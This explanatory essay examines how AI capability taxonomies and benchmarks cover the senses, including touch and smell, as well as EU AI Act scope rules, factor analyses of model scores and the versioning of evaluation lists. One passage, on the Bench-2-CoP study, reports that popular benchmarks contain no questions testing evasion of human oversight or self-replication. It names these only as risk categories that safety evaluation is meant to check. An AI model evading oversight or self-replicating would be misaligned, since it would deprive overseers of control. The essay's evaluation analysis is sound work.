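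Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty using models tested on more than one of them, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch includes any model with at least four results. A model can therefore receive a general capability score without being tested on any benchmark that uses images.

This is a sensible way to compare language models, which are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks. It works because a model's results on some benchmarks help predict its results on others. But Epoch can only check that relationship for the benchmarks it has. None of its data would show whether a model with excellent results in mathematics and coding could also learn to tell when a glass is slipping.

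Neither index is misleading if readers know what went into it. Artificial Analysis says its index measures "language model intelligence" and may not suit every use, so any overstatement comes mostly from people who leave out the words "language model". Epoch's index is easier to misunderstand because its description includes the word "general". A short label next to each score, such as "text and some images, no sound or touch", would prevent most of these misunderstandings.

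### Unsafe deployment: what safety evaluations cover

Reading too much into a safety evaluation is more serious than reading too much into a capability index, because the product may hurt somebody, whereas the index may only lead someone to buy the wrong product.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) reviewed the available tests for harms from generative AI and found that they were concentrated in text, with fewer for images, audio, video or combinations of these. Most tests for multimodal systems examined what a model could do, and few examined how the systems affect their users or society more widely. The review also offers a way to read coverage tables: having many tests for a risk doesn't prove that they cover it well, but if there are none, nobody can currently evaluate that risk.

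*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reported more than 200 known AI safety evaluations, the vast majority focused on text. That figure appears in its discussion of earlier work rather than in a new survey, so it is only modest evidence that the imbalance lasted into 2025.

The 2023 review sorted evaluations by what a system produces, so counts like these can't show which senses go untested. A kitchen robot produces movement, but its dangerous mistakes would also depend on what it failed to sense. Researchers could fill every gap between text, images, audio and video and still have no test of whether the robot can sense a hot pan.

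*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) compares popular benchmarks with a list from the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. For the models that pose the greatest risks, it lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that developers should consider. Prandi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to decide which of these 22 entries each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks tested.

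Experts first labeled 597 of the questions, and their labels were compared with those of three language models. Gemini agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Capability in the code | Questions | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Processing multiple modalities | 9,502 | MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (6,649) |
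| Long-horizon planning | 851 | BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks (574) |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | BBQ, a test of social bias (245) |
| Autonomy | 5 | MMLU (4) |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | None |

No questions tested self-replication or automated AI research either. More than 100,000 counted as tests of hallucination, largely because Gemini treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

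Multimodal processing accounts for 81% of all the capability labels, but Prandi and colleagues warn that this apparent coverage is illusory, because most of the questions describe something visual in words. For example, a model with no vision could answer a geometry question that explains a diagram without showing it. Such a question belongs with the audio questions that models could answer from a good caption.

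Of the 277 questions that Gemini labelled as testing control of physical systems, 245 come from BBQ. BBQ asks about stereotypes, and it is hard to see how that could test whether a model can operate a robot. If all 245 labels are wrong, only 32 questions remain out of nearly 195,000. The comparison with experts can't show whether they are wrong, because a sample of 597 would include only about one question with a label this rare. The high kappa therefore mostly reflects how well Gemini labelled the common capabilities.

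The study's headline numbers apply to only some kinds of benchmark. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading developers often cited, plus Humanity's Last Exam, and left out tests of coding and mathematics. Nearly all the questions are text, so the study cannot show how well specialised vision or robotics tests cover the code. It also cannot show what developers test in private. It does support the narrower conclusion that popular public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a model is safe.

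The code's list also leaves a modality unspecified. Prandi and colleagues summarise the entry on multiple modalities as covering text, images, audio "or other data types". Touch and smell would have to fall under "other data types". A developer who tested only images could report a result for the entry, and the report would look complete.

### Neglected research: work on smell and touch

A list might also draw research away from the senses it omits. A student who wants to build a test of smell can't justify it by pointing to an untested entry in DeepMind's taxonomy. But there is little evidence that the current lists have had this effect, and work on these senses had begun before either list came out.

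*SmellNet*, a dataset for teaching machines to recognise smells, appeared in June 2025, four months before the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and nine months before DeepMind's framework. It contains more than 828,000 data points recorded with cheap, portable gas sensors from 50 substances and 43 mixtures. The samples were foods and natural objects. It also includes results from gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, a laboratory method that separates a sample into its chemical components and identifies them.

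The dataset supports two tests, naming a single substance and predicting what is in a mixture. It comes with ScentFormer, a model built for these tests, which uses changes in the sensor readings over time. ScentFormer trains on short, overlapping stretches of each recording to get more examples from the same data.

The 828,000 data points average about 8,900 for each substance or mixture, but they must come from far fewer separate recordings, because gas sensors take many readings in a row from one food sample. Readings a moment apart are almost the same, so if part of a recording goes into training and the rest into the test, a model can score well by recognising that recording without having learned the smell. Evaluators should keep each recording entirely in training or entirely in the test, and preferably use test recordings from different days than the training ones.

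For the kitchen robot, the mixtures are probably the most relevant part, since it has to pick out the smell of milk while onions are frying. But a system that recognises milk may be unable to tell whether the milk has gone off. Testing this would require recordings from the same cartons as they aged, and laboratory checks of which ones were still safe to drink.

Another large smell dataset, *New York Smells* (2025), followed in November. It cites a 2005 paper on using a portable electronic nose to identify beef inoculated with salmonella, so engineers were working on machines that smell unsafe food two decades before the current taxonomies left smell without entries. The field is still small. *SmellNet* describes its dataset of 93 substances and mixtures as "comparatively large". The taxonomies didn't cause this, but an entry for smell might help future researchers explain why their work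 matters.

A developer needs to know how much touch adds to what a robot can already see, and can measure this with a controlled comparison between two versions of the same robot, one with touch and one without. Both versions should keep their tactile sensors, because removing them would change the shape and grip of the fingertips. The version without touch should receive constant sensor readings that carry no information. The developer should also train the two versions separately, since a robot that has learned to rely on touch and then loses it will do worse than one that never had it.

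In an invented example, each version tries to carry a glass 100 times under three conditions.

| Condition | Carried safely, camera only | Carried safely, camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Dry glass, in full view | 96 | 97 |
| Wet glass, in full view | 81 | 92 |
| Wet glass, fingers hiding the point of contact | 58 | 90 |

The one-point difference for dry glasses could easily be chance, but the 32-point difference in the last row is more than five times its standard error. If the developer had tested only dry glasses in good light, touch would have looked like a waste of money. The benefit is greatest where the camera can't see what is happening, which also explains why touch helps.

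A robot can have a crude sense of touch without any tactile sensors. Its motors draw more current when its fingers press against something, and its software may use that signal to judge its grip. A developer who ignored this when comparing the robot with and without tactile sensors could conclude that touch adds little, even though both versions had some of it. To make the comparison fair, the developer would need to either remove the motor signal from the version without sensors or describe the result as the benefit of better touch.

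### How a list of modalities sets legal scope

Modalities can also help determine which companies a law applies to. The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models several duties, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. It defines these models partly by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of tasks. As with Levels of AGI, someone has to decide how wide that range must be.

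The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid a list of tasks altogether. The Commission did not think it feasible to specify every capability a general-purpose model must have, so it chose two properties that a company can check easily. Under its indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if

- its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic, and
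- it can generate language (as text or audio), or generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission believes no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. It considers image and video generators narrower but still flexible enough to qualify.

Apart from the text prompt for an image or video, the criterion is about outputs, so a sense of touch doesn't affect whether a model meets it. For example, a developer might use 10²⁴ operations to train a robot-control model that takes in camera images and pressure readings and produces only movements. The model would exceed the computing threshold tenfold but fail the modality condition, so the criterion would suggest that it isn't general-purpose, even if it could do hundreds of household jobs. If it were built on a language model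 and could still write text, it would meet both conditions.

The Commission allows for exceptions in both directions. A model that transcribes speech can pass both conditions and still fall outside the rules because it does only one thing. A model that fails the criterion can, in exceptional cases, still count as general-purpose if it shows significant generality and can perform a wide range of tasks competently. The robot-control model might qualify this way, but its developer would have to argue the point without a simple criterion. The Commission's examples offer little help, because the game-playing and weather models it rules out are narrow as well as unable to generate language, or images or video from text.

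The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines matter in practice because the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

*EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, shows that an earlier working paper proposed a threshold of 10²² operations and the ability to generate text or images. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that some of its smaller example models, which universities and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not the kind it wanted to regulate.

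It is less clear whether the Commission has revised the guidelines since. The final text is dated 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's update, gives 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. It reports the same threshold of 10²³, so the later dates are not evidence that the threshold has changed.

The Commission says it may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose. If it chose one of the composite indices above, that index's omissions would have legal consequences. A robot-control model that can't write would score close to zero and look far less general than it is.

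A kitchen robot has to meet other requirements even if it falls outside the rules for general-purpose models. A robot sold in the EU would probably count as machinery. According to Mayer Brown, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act moves most of the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write rules under that regulation for high-risk safety components.

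The approach in the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems suits the robot better. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that an AI component can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its maker calls it. The example is software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient. Its maker may describe it as a way to save energy, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. By the same reasoning, software that decides whether a pan is cool enough to hand over could be a safety component even if the maker advertises it as a convenience. An official can apply this test without a list of senses, but needs an accurate account of what happens when the component gets something wrong.

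### When leaving out a sense is reasonable

Many systems never need to touch or smell anything, and a developer can object to testing them for either sense. An audit of a translation service's tasks, for example, would find none that require touch or smell. The objection holds as long as the product keeps to that purpose, but not if the company also calls the underlying model general, or if a customer connects the model to a robot, as Artificial Analysis has done with leading language models in its simulation.

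Mayer Brown reports that under the EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Evaluators could apply the same rule to claims about ability. A developer who says a system is "for any task a person can do" would have to test touch or state that it is missing, but wouldn't need to report on it if the system were described as "for translating documents".

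A test of touch may measure only the quality of the sensor. An evaluator can check by running the test twice, once with readings from the robot's own fingertips and once with readings from laboratory equipment. If the robot detects 55 of 100 slips with its own sensors and 93 with the laboratory readings, the fingertip sensors are the main problem. If it detects about 55 both times, the problem is probably how the software interprets the signal.

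The worry is justified when comparing two systems' cognitive abilities, because the one with the more expensive hand would have an unfair advantage. It doesn't matter when someone is deciding whether to put the robot in a kitchen, because a broken glass is a problem whichever part is at fault. Burnell and colleagues could treat touch as they treat speed, by reporting it separately alongside the cognitive profile.

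Cost is the most practical objection. An audit on paper needs little more than a few days and someone who knows the job, so cost is rarely a reason to skip it. Building the tests costs much more. A proper test of spoiled milk, with cartons at several ages and a laboratory to check them, might cost £100,000, so a university group with one prototype would do better to have a person smell the milk.

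The calculation changes with the number of robots. If each robot opens 100 cartons a year and misses spoiled milk at the rate in the earlier example, it will pour about one bad carton a year. A company that sells 50,000 robots would be responsible for about 50,000 bad cartons a year, and the test would cost it £2 per robot. The company might also find from the audit that it can avoid the test, for instance by selling the robot with an instruction that a person must check the milk, as long as it tells buyers why.

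## Checking the list against how systems behave, and revising it

An audit of a robot's job can show that a taxonomy lacks an entry. To check whether the existing entries are the right ones, researchers need results from many AI systems. They can then see whether systems that score higher on one test under a heading also tend to score higher on the others, and whether a system's scores predict its performance on tasks it hasn't faced.

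### Do tests under one heading rise and fall together?

If visual counting and object recognition both belong under perception, systems that are good at one should usually be good at the other. That correlation should also be stronger than the one between counting and, say, planning. Factor analysis can test this, with AI models as the test-takers.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models' scores on 27 tasks almost three years before DeepMind published the taxonomy on which Ryan Burnell is first author. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Most tasks grouped as expected, but two tests of deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on the reasoning factor. DeepMind's taxonomy puts deductive and inductive reasoning under one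 faculty. The weak loadings are only mild evidence against that grouping, because 29 models is a small sample and the statistical model fitted the data poorly.

A much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), found less support for its categories. It used 12 tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac expected the scores of 591 language models to show a factor for each ability, with a general factor above them. Fitting that structure didn't produce a usable solution. A structure with a general factor and one combined factor for knowledge and reading fitted much better.

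Ilić and Gignac had classed HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, as fluid reasoning. But its scores correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as reading, and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests. Averaging the three reasoning tests would therefore have combined scores that followed quite different patterns.

More recent analyses mostly find one dominant factor. They include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses scores from July 2026.

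| Study | AI models | Tests | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% (all three) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% (general factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |

The researchers used slightly different statistical methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. For comparison, the general factor in human test scores usually explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

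Zhu's 96 entries are configurations, so the same model can appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step computer tasks. These four didn't form a factor of their own, though a buyer might expect them to measure something that exam questions miss.

None of these studies used tests written for DeepMind's ten faculties, and they provide very little evidence about perception. Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66. Touch is even harder to study this way, because a test on which every model scores zero can't produce a factor, just as a test on which every adult gets full marks can't. The absence of a touch factor is therefore no reason to leave touch off a list.

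### Why one factor may not mean one ability

Two tests can correlate because both depend on the model's size, measured by its number of parameters. If each correlates at 0.85 with size and they have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this happens in many factor analyses of language models, where the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size.

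Model size only partly explains why benchmark scores correlate. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor. Squaring this suggests that size accounts for about 29% of the variation in the factor, although the true share is probably higher because the relationship wasn't a straight line. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size from a set of benchmark scores, the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48, a large drop that still left the benchmarks with a good deal in common.

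Krakauer describes other causes that have no close equivalent in human testing. Later models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so release order alone makes scores on different tests rise together. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A company that improves its collection may raise its model's scores in both physics and history, even if the model answers the two kinds of question in unrelated ways. Developers also work to improve their results on well-known benchmarks, often several at once.

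Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has begun to weaken. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024. The second figure is very weak evidence, because with only four models, the first component would typically explain more than half of the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

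Developers now rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points. The drop was 14.9 points, so Zhu recorded the prediction as failed.

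An evaluator could use the same kind of adjustment to check a taxonomy. Suppose every test correlates at *s* with model size, and two of the tests correlate at *r* with each other. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of size is

(*r* − *s*²) ÷ (1 − *s*²).

In an invented example, *s* is 0.85. Tests under the same faculty correlate at 0.86 on average, and tests under different faculties at 0.75. These figures are close enough that the evaluator might conclude the faculties are all one ability. After the adjustment, the figures are 0.50 and 0.10, which supports keeping the faculties separate.

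A bifactor model does a similar job when the cause of the general factor is unknown. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), the model divides the variation in each test item between a general factor and a factor specific to one benchmark. An evaluator could group items by faculty instead of benchmark and check whether perception tests, for example, have anything in common beyond the general factor. The model assumes that the general and specific factors are uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* considers unlikely for real capabilities.

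Adjusting for release date can also remove too much. Later models are better at many things, so part of what the adjustment removes is real progress. Evaluators should publish the correlations before and after the adjustment.

### Can several scores predict better than one?

Zhu's second test led to a different answer about the same benchmarks. It hid each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, once using a single general factor and once using three factors.

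The three-factor version did better with the statistical methods that fitted best, reducing mean squared error by 0.037. Zhu had rescaled the scores to have a variance of 1, so this is about 4% of the variation. The three-factor version did worse with methods based on decision trees. Its advantage with the best-fitting methods also appeared for the other eight benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that professional work needs a special ability.

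This effect is small, but it matters for anyone thinking of merging entries. The usual statistical rules gave only one factor, yet discarding the rest lost some useful information. Similarly, one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in the data from *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), but the best number of dimensions for prediction varied and was sometimes more than three.

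### Rating the demands of a task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set out to predict whether a system will answer a particular question correctly. Most benchmarks can't do this, because a score of 80% on a mathematics test, for example, implies the same chance of a correct answer on the easiest question as on the hardest.

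They began by rating the questions. Their 18 scales run from 0, for a question that doesn't require the ability at all, to "5+". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much time it takes. In one of their examples, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

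GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions of each level with three examples. Five people independently rated a sample and then agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with those ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The next step was to estimate the abilities of 15 language models. To find a model's level in natural science, the researchers took questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. A simple curve of this kind is

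probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *d* is the question's demand, *a* is the model's ability and *k* sets how steeply success falls. When demand equals ability, the probability is exactly 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If *k* were 1.5, it would answer about 88% of level 3 questions correctly and 26% of level 5 questions.

The ability estimate is more stable than an average score. Llama answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If an evaluator added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, that average would fall below 40%, but the estimated ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also doesn't change when somebody tests a new model, whereas factor scores and percentiles depend on which other models were tested.

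As Romero and colleagues' work suggests, equal numbers on different scales may still not mean equal ability.

### How well do the ratings predict?

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor took a question's 18 ratings, plus a nineteenth number for how hard the answer was to guess, and estimated the probability that the model would answer correctly.

They measured the predictor's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong, with both questions picked at random. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The table gives averages across the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

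| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Llama model trained on the question text | Simple word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings had no advantage over the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the ratings describe something that carries over from one kind of question to another, which is what a taxonomy's designers should hope for.

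The predictions were less reliable for models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the shortage would now be worse.

Good predictions also don't show that every entry is necessary. In the study, six of the scales, chosen for their usefulness, predicted almost as well as the full set. The predictor could also use information that has nothing to do with cognition, such as the number of answer options. So the study supports rating tasks by their demands more strongly than it supports any particular list of 18.

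The first version of the scales covers only text, so none of the 18 covers seeing, hearing, touch, smell or sensing temperature. Zhou and colleagues adapted their list from an earlier one, dropping auditory processing because it didn't apply to language models. They also left out robotics and systems that take in images or sound. The list includes spatial reasoning, but only for written questions.

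The method could include these senses if somebody wrote the scales and collected the tasks. On a touch scale, level 1 might be telling glass from sandpaper, level 3 telling cotton from linen, and level 4 noticing that a wet glass has begun to slip. An evaluator could then estimate a kitchen robot's level from its success on these tasks and predict whether it could do a job it hadn't tried. GPT-4o's ratings would need checking against people handling real objects, because the model has no sense of touch.

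### From test scores to real jobs

All the predictions so far estimate performance on one set of test questions from performance on another. Burnell and colleagues concede that nobody has yet shown how scores on the faculties they list relate to performance in real use.

A study of that relationship could start with the system that counts passengers on railway platforms. In a hypothetical example, researchers test 30 systems on all ten faculties, then measure how accurately each counts passengers at several stations. They predict each system's accuracy from the results of the other 29. If they use only its overall average, the mean error is 9 percentage points. If they add its visual counting score, the error falls to 5 points. That would be good evidence that the visual counting entry is useful to a railway company. If the error stayed at 9, the company could ignore the entry, though other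 users might still need it.

The company would still need to run its own trial even if the result were good. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the predictor ranks about one in four pairs of questions in the wrong order. That is accurate enough to help choose what to investigate, but not to decide whether a platform is safe. Burnell and colleagues still want tests of the whole deployment to inform release decisions and help predict a system's economic effects.

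### When to add, split, merge or retire an entry

Burnell and colleagues say that future versions of their taxonomy will have to include new abilities that AI systems develop, but they don't set rules for adding them. The two checks suggest some rules.

| Change | Good reason | Insufficient reason on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Add | A real task needs an ability that no entry covers, and someone can define it clearly enough to test | Somebody has published a new benchmark |
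| Split | Systems often have one part of an ability without the other | Some tests of the ability are harder than others |
| Merge | Scores stay almost identical after adjusting for size and date, and keeping them separate doesn't improve predictions | One factor explains most of the variance |
| Retire | The entry duplicates another or no longer applies to any system in use | Every leading system passes the test |

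DeepMind's own examples of abilities that people lack, such as LiDAR, need different treatment. LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. The taxonomy already lists depth perception, but it defines this as a visual ability, and LiDAR also works in complete darkness. A separate entry for LiDAR would therefore tell users something new.

A human baseline for LiDAR would be meaningless, because any working system would outscore every person. Giving people a laser rangefinder would only test the rangefinder. Evaluators should report LiDAR results in physical units, such as an average error of 4 centimetres at 15 metres, and leave them out of comparisons with people.

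The other example is native image generation, where a system produces a picture directly instead of drawing it. DeepMind's generation faculty covers text, audio, actions and thoughts, but has no entry for images. Here, systems can be compared with people. An evaluator could ask both for a picture of seven cups, two of them upside down, and give the people a pencil or a drawing program. Judges could check the number of cups and which way up they are, and ignore shaky lines.

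Creativity is another candidate. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The share hardly changed without storytelling. The tests therefore measure something in common, but it could be the same general factor that runs through every other benchmark. They would justify a new faculty only if they correlated more strongly with each other than with tests of reasoning or knowledge. The scoring method may also contribute to the shared variance, since the figure was 85.5% for tests graded by language models and 73.6% for those scored by formula.

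For touch and smell, evaluators should define each capability first and test it later. They can list "identify a substance by smell" today, mark it as untested, and add a test once a sensor gives consistent readings, other laboratories can buy it, and a suitable dataset exists. Each of SmellNet's two tests already suggests an entry for the list. Detecting spoiled food would stay on the list untested until somebody collected the right recordings.

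Splitting an ability is justified when many systems do one part of it well and another badly. For example, visual counting currently covers both seeing at a glance that there are three dots and counting 40 people one by one. If many systems did only one of these well, even with equally clear pictures, a single score would hide the difference. Burnell, Hao and colleagues found a stronger sign of separate abilities in their 2023 data. Models that developers had trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on predicting text. A single underlying ability couldn't easily produce that pattern, although those models may also have differed in other ways.

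Although Ilić and Gignac's results seem to support merging knowledge with reading, they can't show that the two abilities overlap, because the tests themselves overlapped. Two of the three reading tests were history exams, in which a model that knew the history could answer some questions without understanding the passage. Before merging the entries, an evaluator should try passages about invented events. If knowledgeable models lost their advantage, the overlap between the original tests would explain the results, and the entries should stay separate.

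Correlations can also disappear when developers change how they build systems. Two abilities may rise together for years because every company trains for both, until one company releases a system with only the first. Merging two scores in a summary is therefore safer than deleting one entry from the list.

Retiring a test is less drastic than removing an ability from the list. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and others that found nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning leading models scored too high for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. If every system can count three dots, the evaluator needs harder pictures but should still run the old test occasionally, in case an update breaks something. An ability can come off the list when listing it no longer serves a purpose. DeepMind lists the ability to tell letters apart in text because today's models receive text as tokens.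 If developers switched to systems that read pages as images, that entry would duplicate one under vision.

### Version numbers and re-scoring

Any of these changes can alter a system's score even when the system stays the same, so every published result should name the taxonomy version, the test version and the harness. A correction to the wording could turn version 1.0 into 1.0.1, and a new entry that doesn't count toward the total could make it 1.1. Anything that changed the total would require version 2.0.

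In this invented example, version 2 adds touch as an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A, released in 2026 | 70.0% | 63.6% |
| System B, released in 2027 | Not run | 68.0% |

A reader who compared A's published 70% with B's 68% would think that AI had got worse. Running A on version 2 shows that B is 4.4 points ahead. If A were no longer available, the evaluator could instead calculate B's score on the ten original domains. B scores 8% on touch, so its average on the other ten is 74%, four points more than A's. This comparison is valid only if version 2 keeps the old tests unchanged.

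If the evaluator has saved every answer, merging two domains or changing their weights requires a new calculation but no new tests. Zhu published a digital fingerprint of the leaderboard snapshot, so anyone can check whether a score in the underlying data has been altered.

Zhou and colleagues propose extending their scales by keeping the existing levels from 0 to 5+ and writing a second set of descriptions, from 5 to 10+, for questions already rated 5+. An older model would fail most of the new questions, so its estimated ability would hardly change. Re-scoring needn't use the full set of questions either, since the researchers got nearly the same profiles from a smaller set. *Scales++* (2025) has since used 16 of their scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks.

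The human baseline needs the same care, because new questions require new volunteers, who may be better or worse at the tests than the original group. Evaluators should also give the new volunteers some of the old questions, so that the two groups can be compared. If the first group counted correctly in 80% of the pictures shown to both groups and the second in 86%, the second group is probably stronger, and a system that ranks lower against the second group than it did against the first may not have changed.

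The people who revise the list may also have an interest in the result, since a developer could raise its system's total score by removing an entry that the system fails. Publishing the rules before anyone sees the new scores would make this harder.
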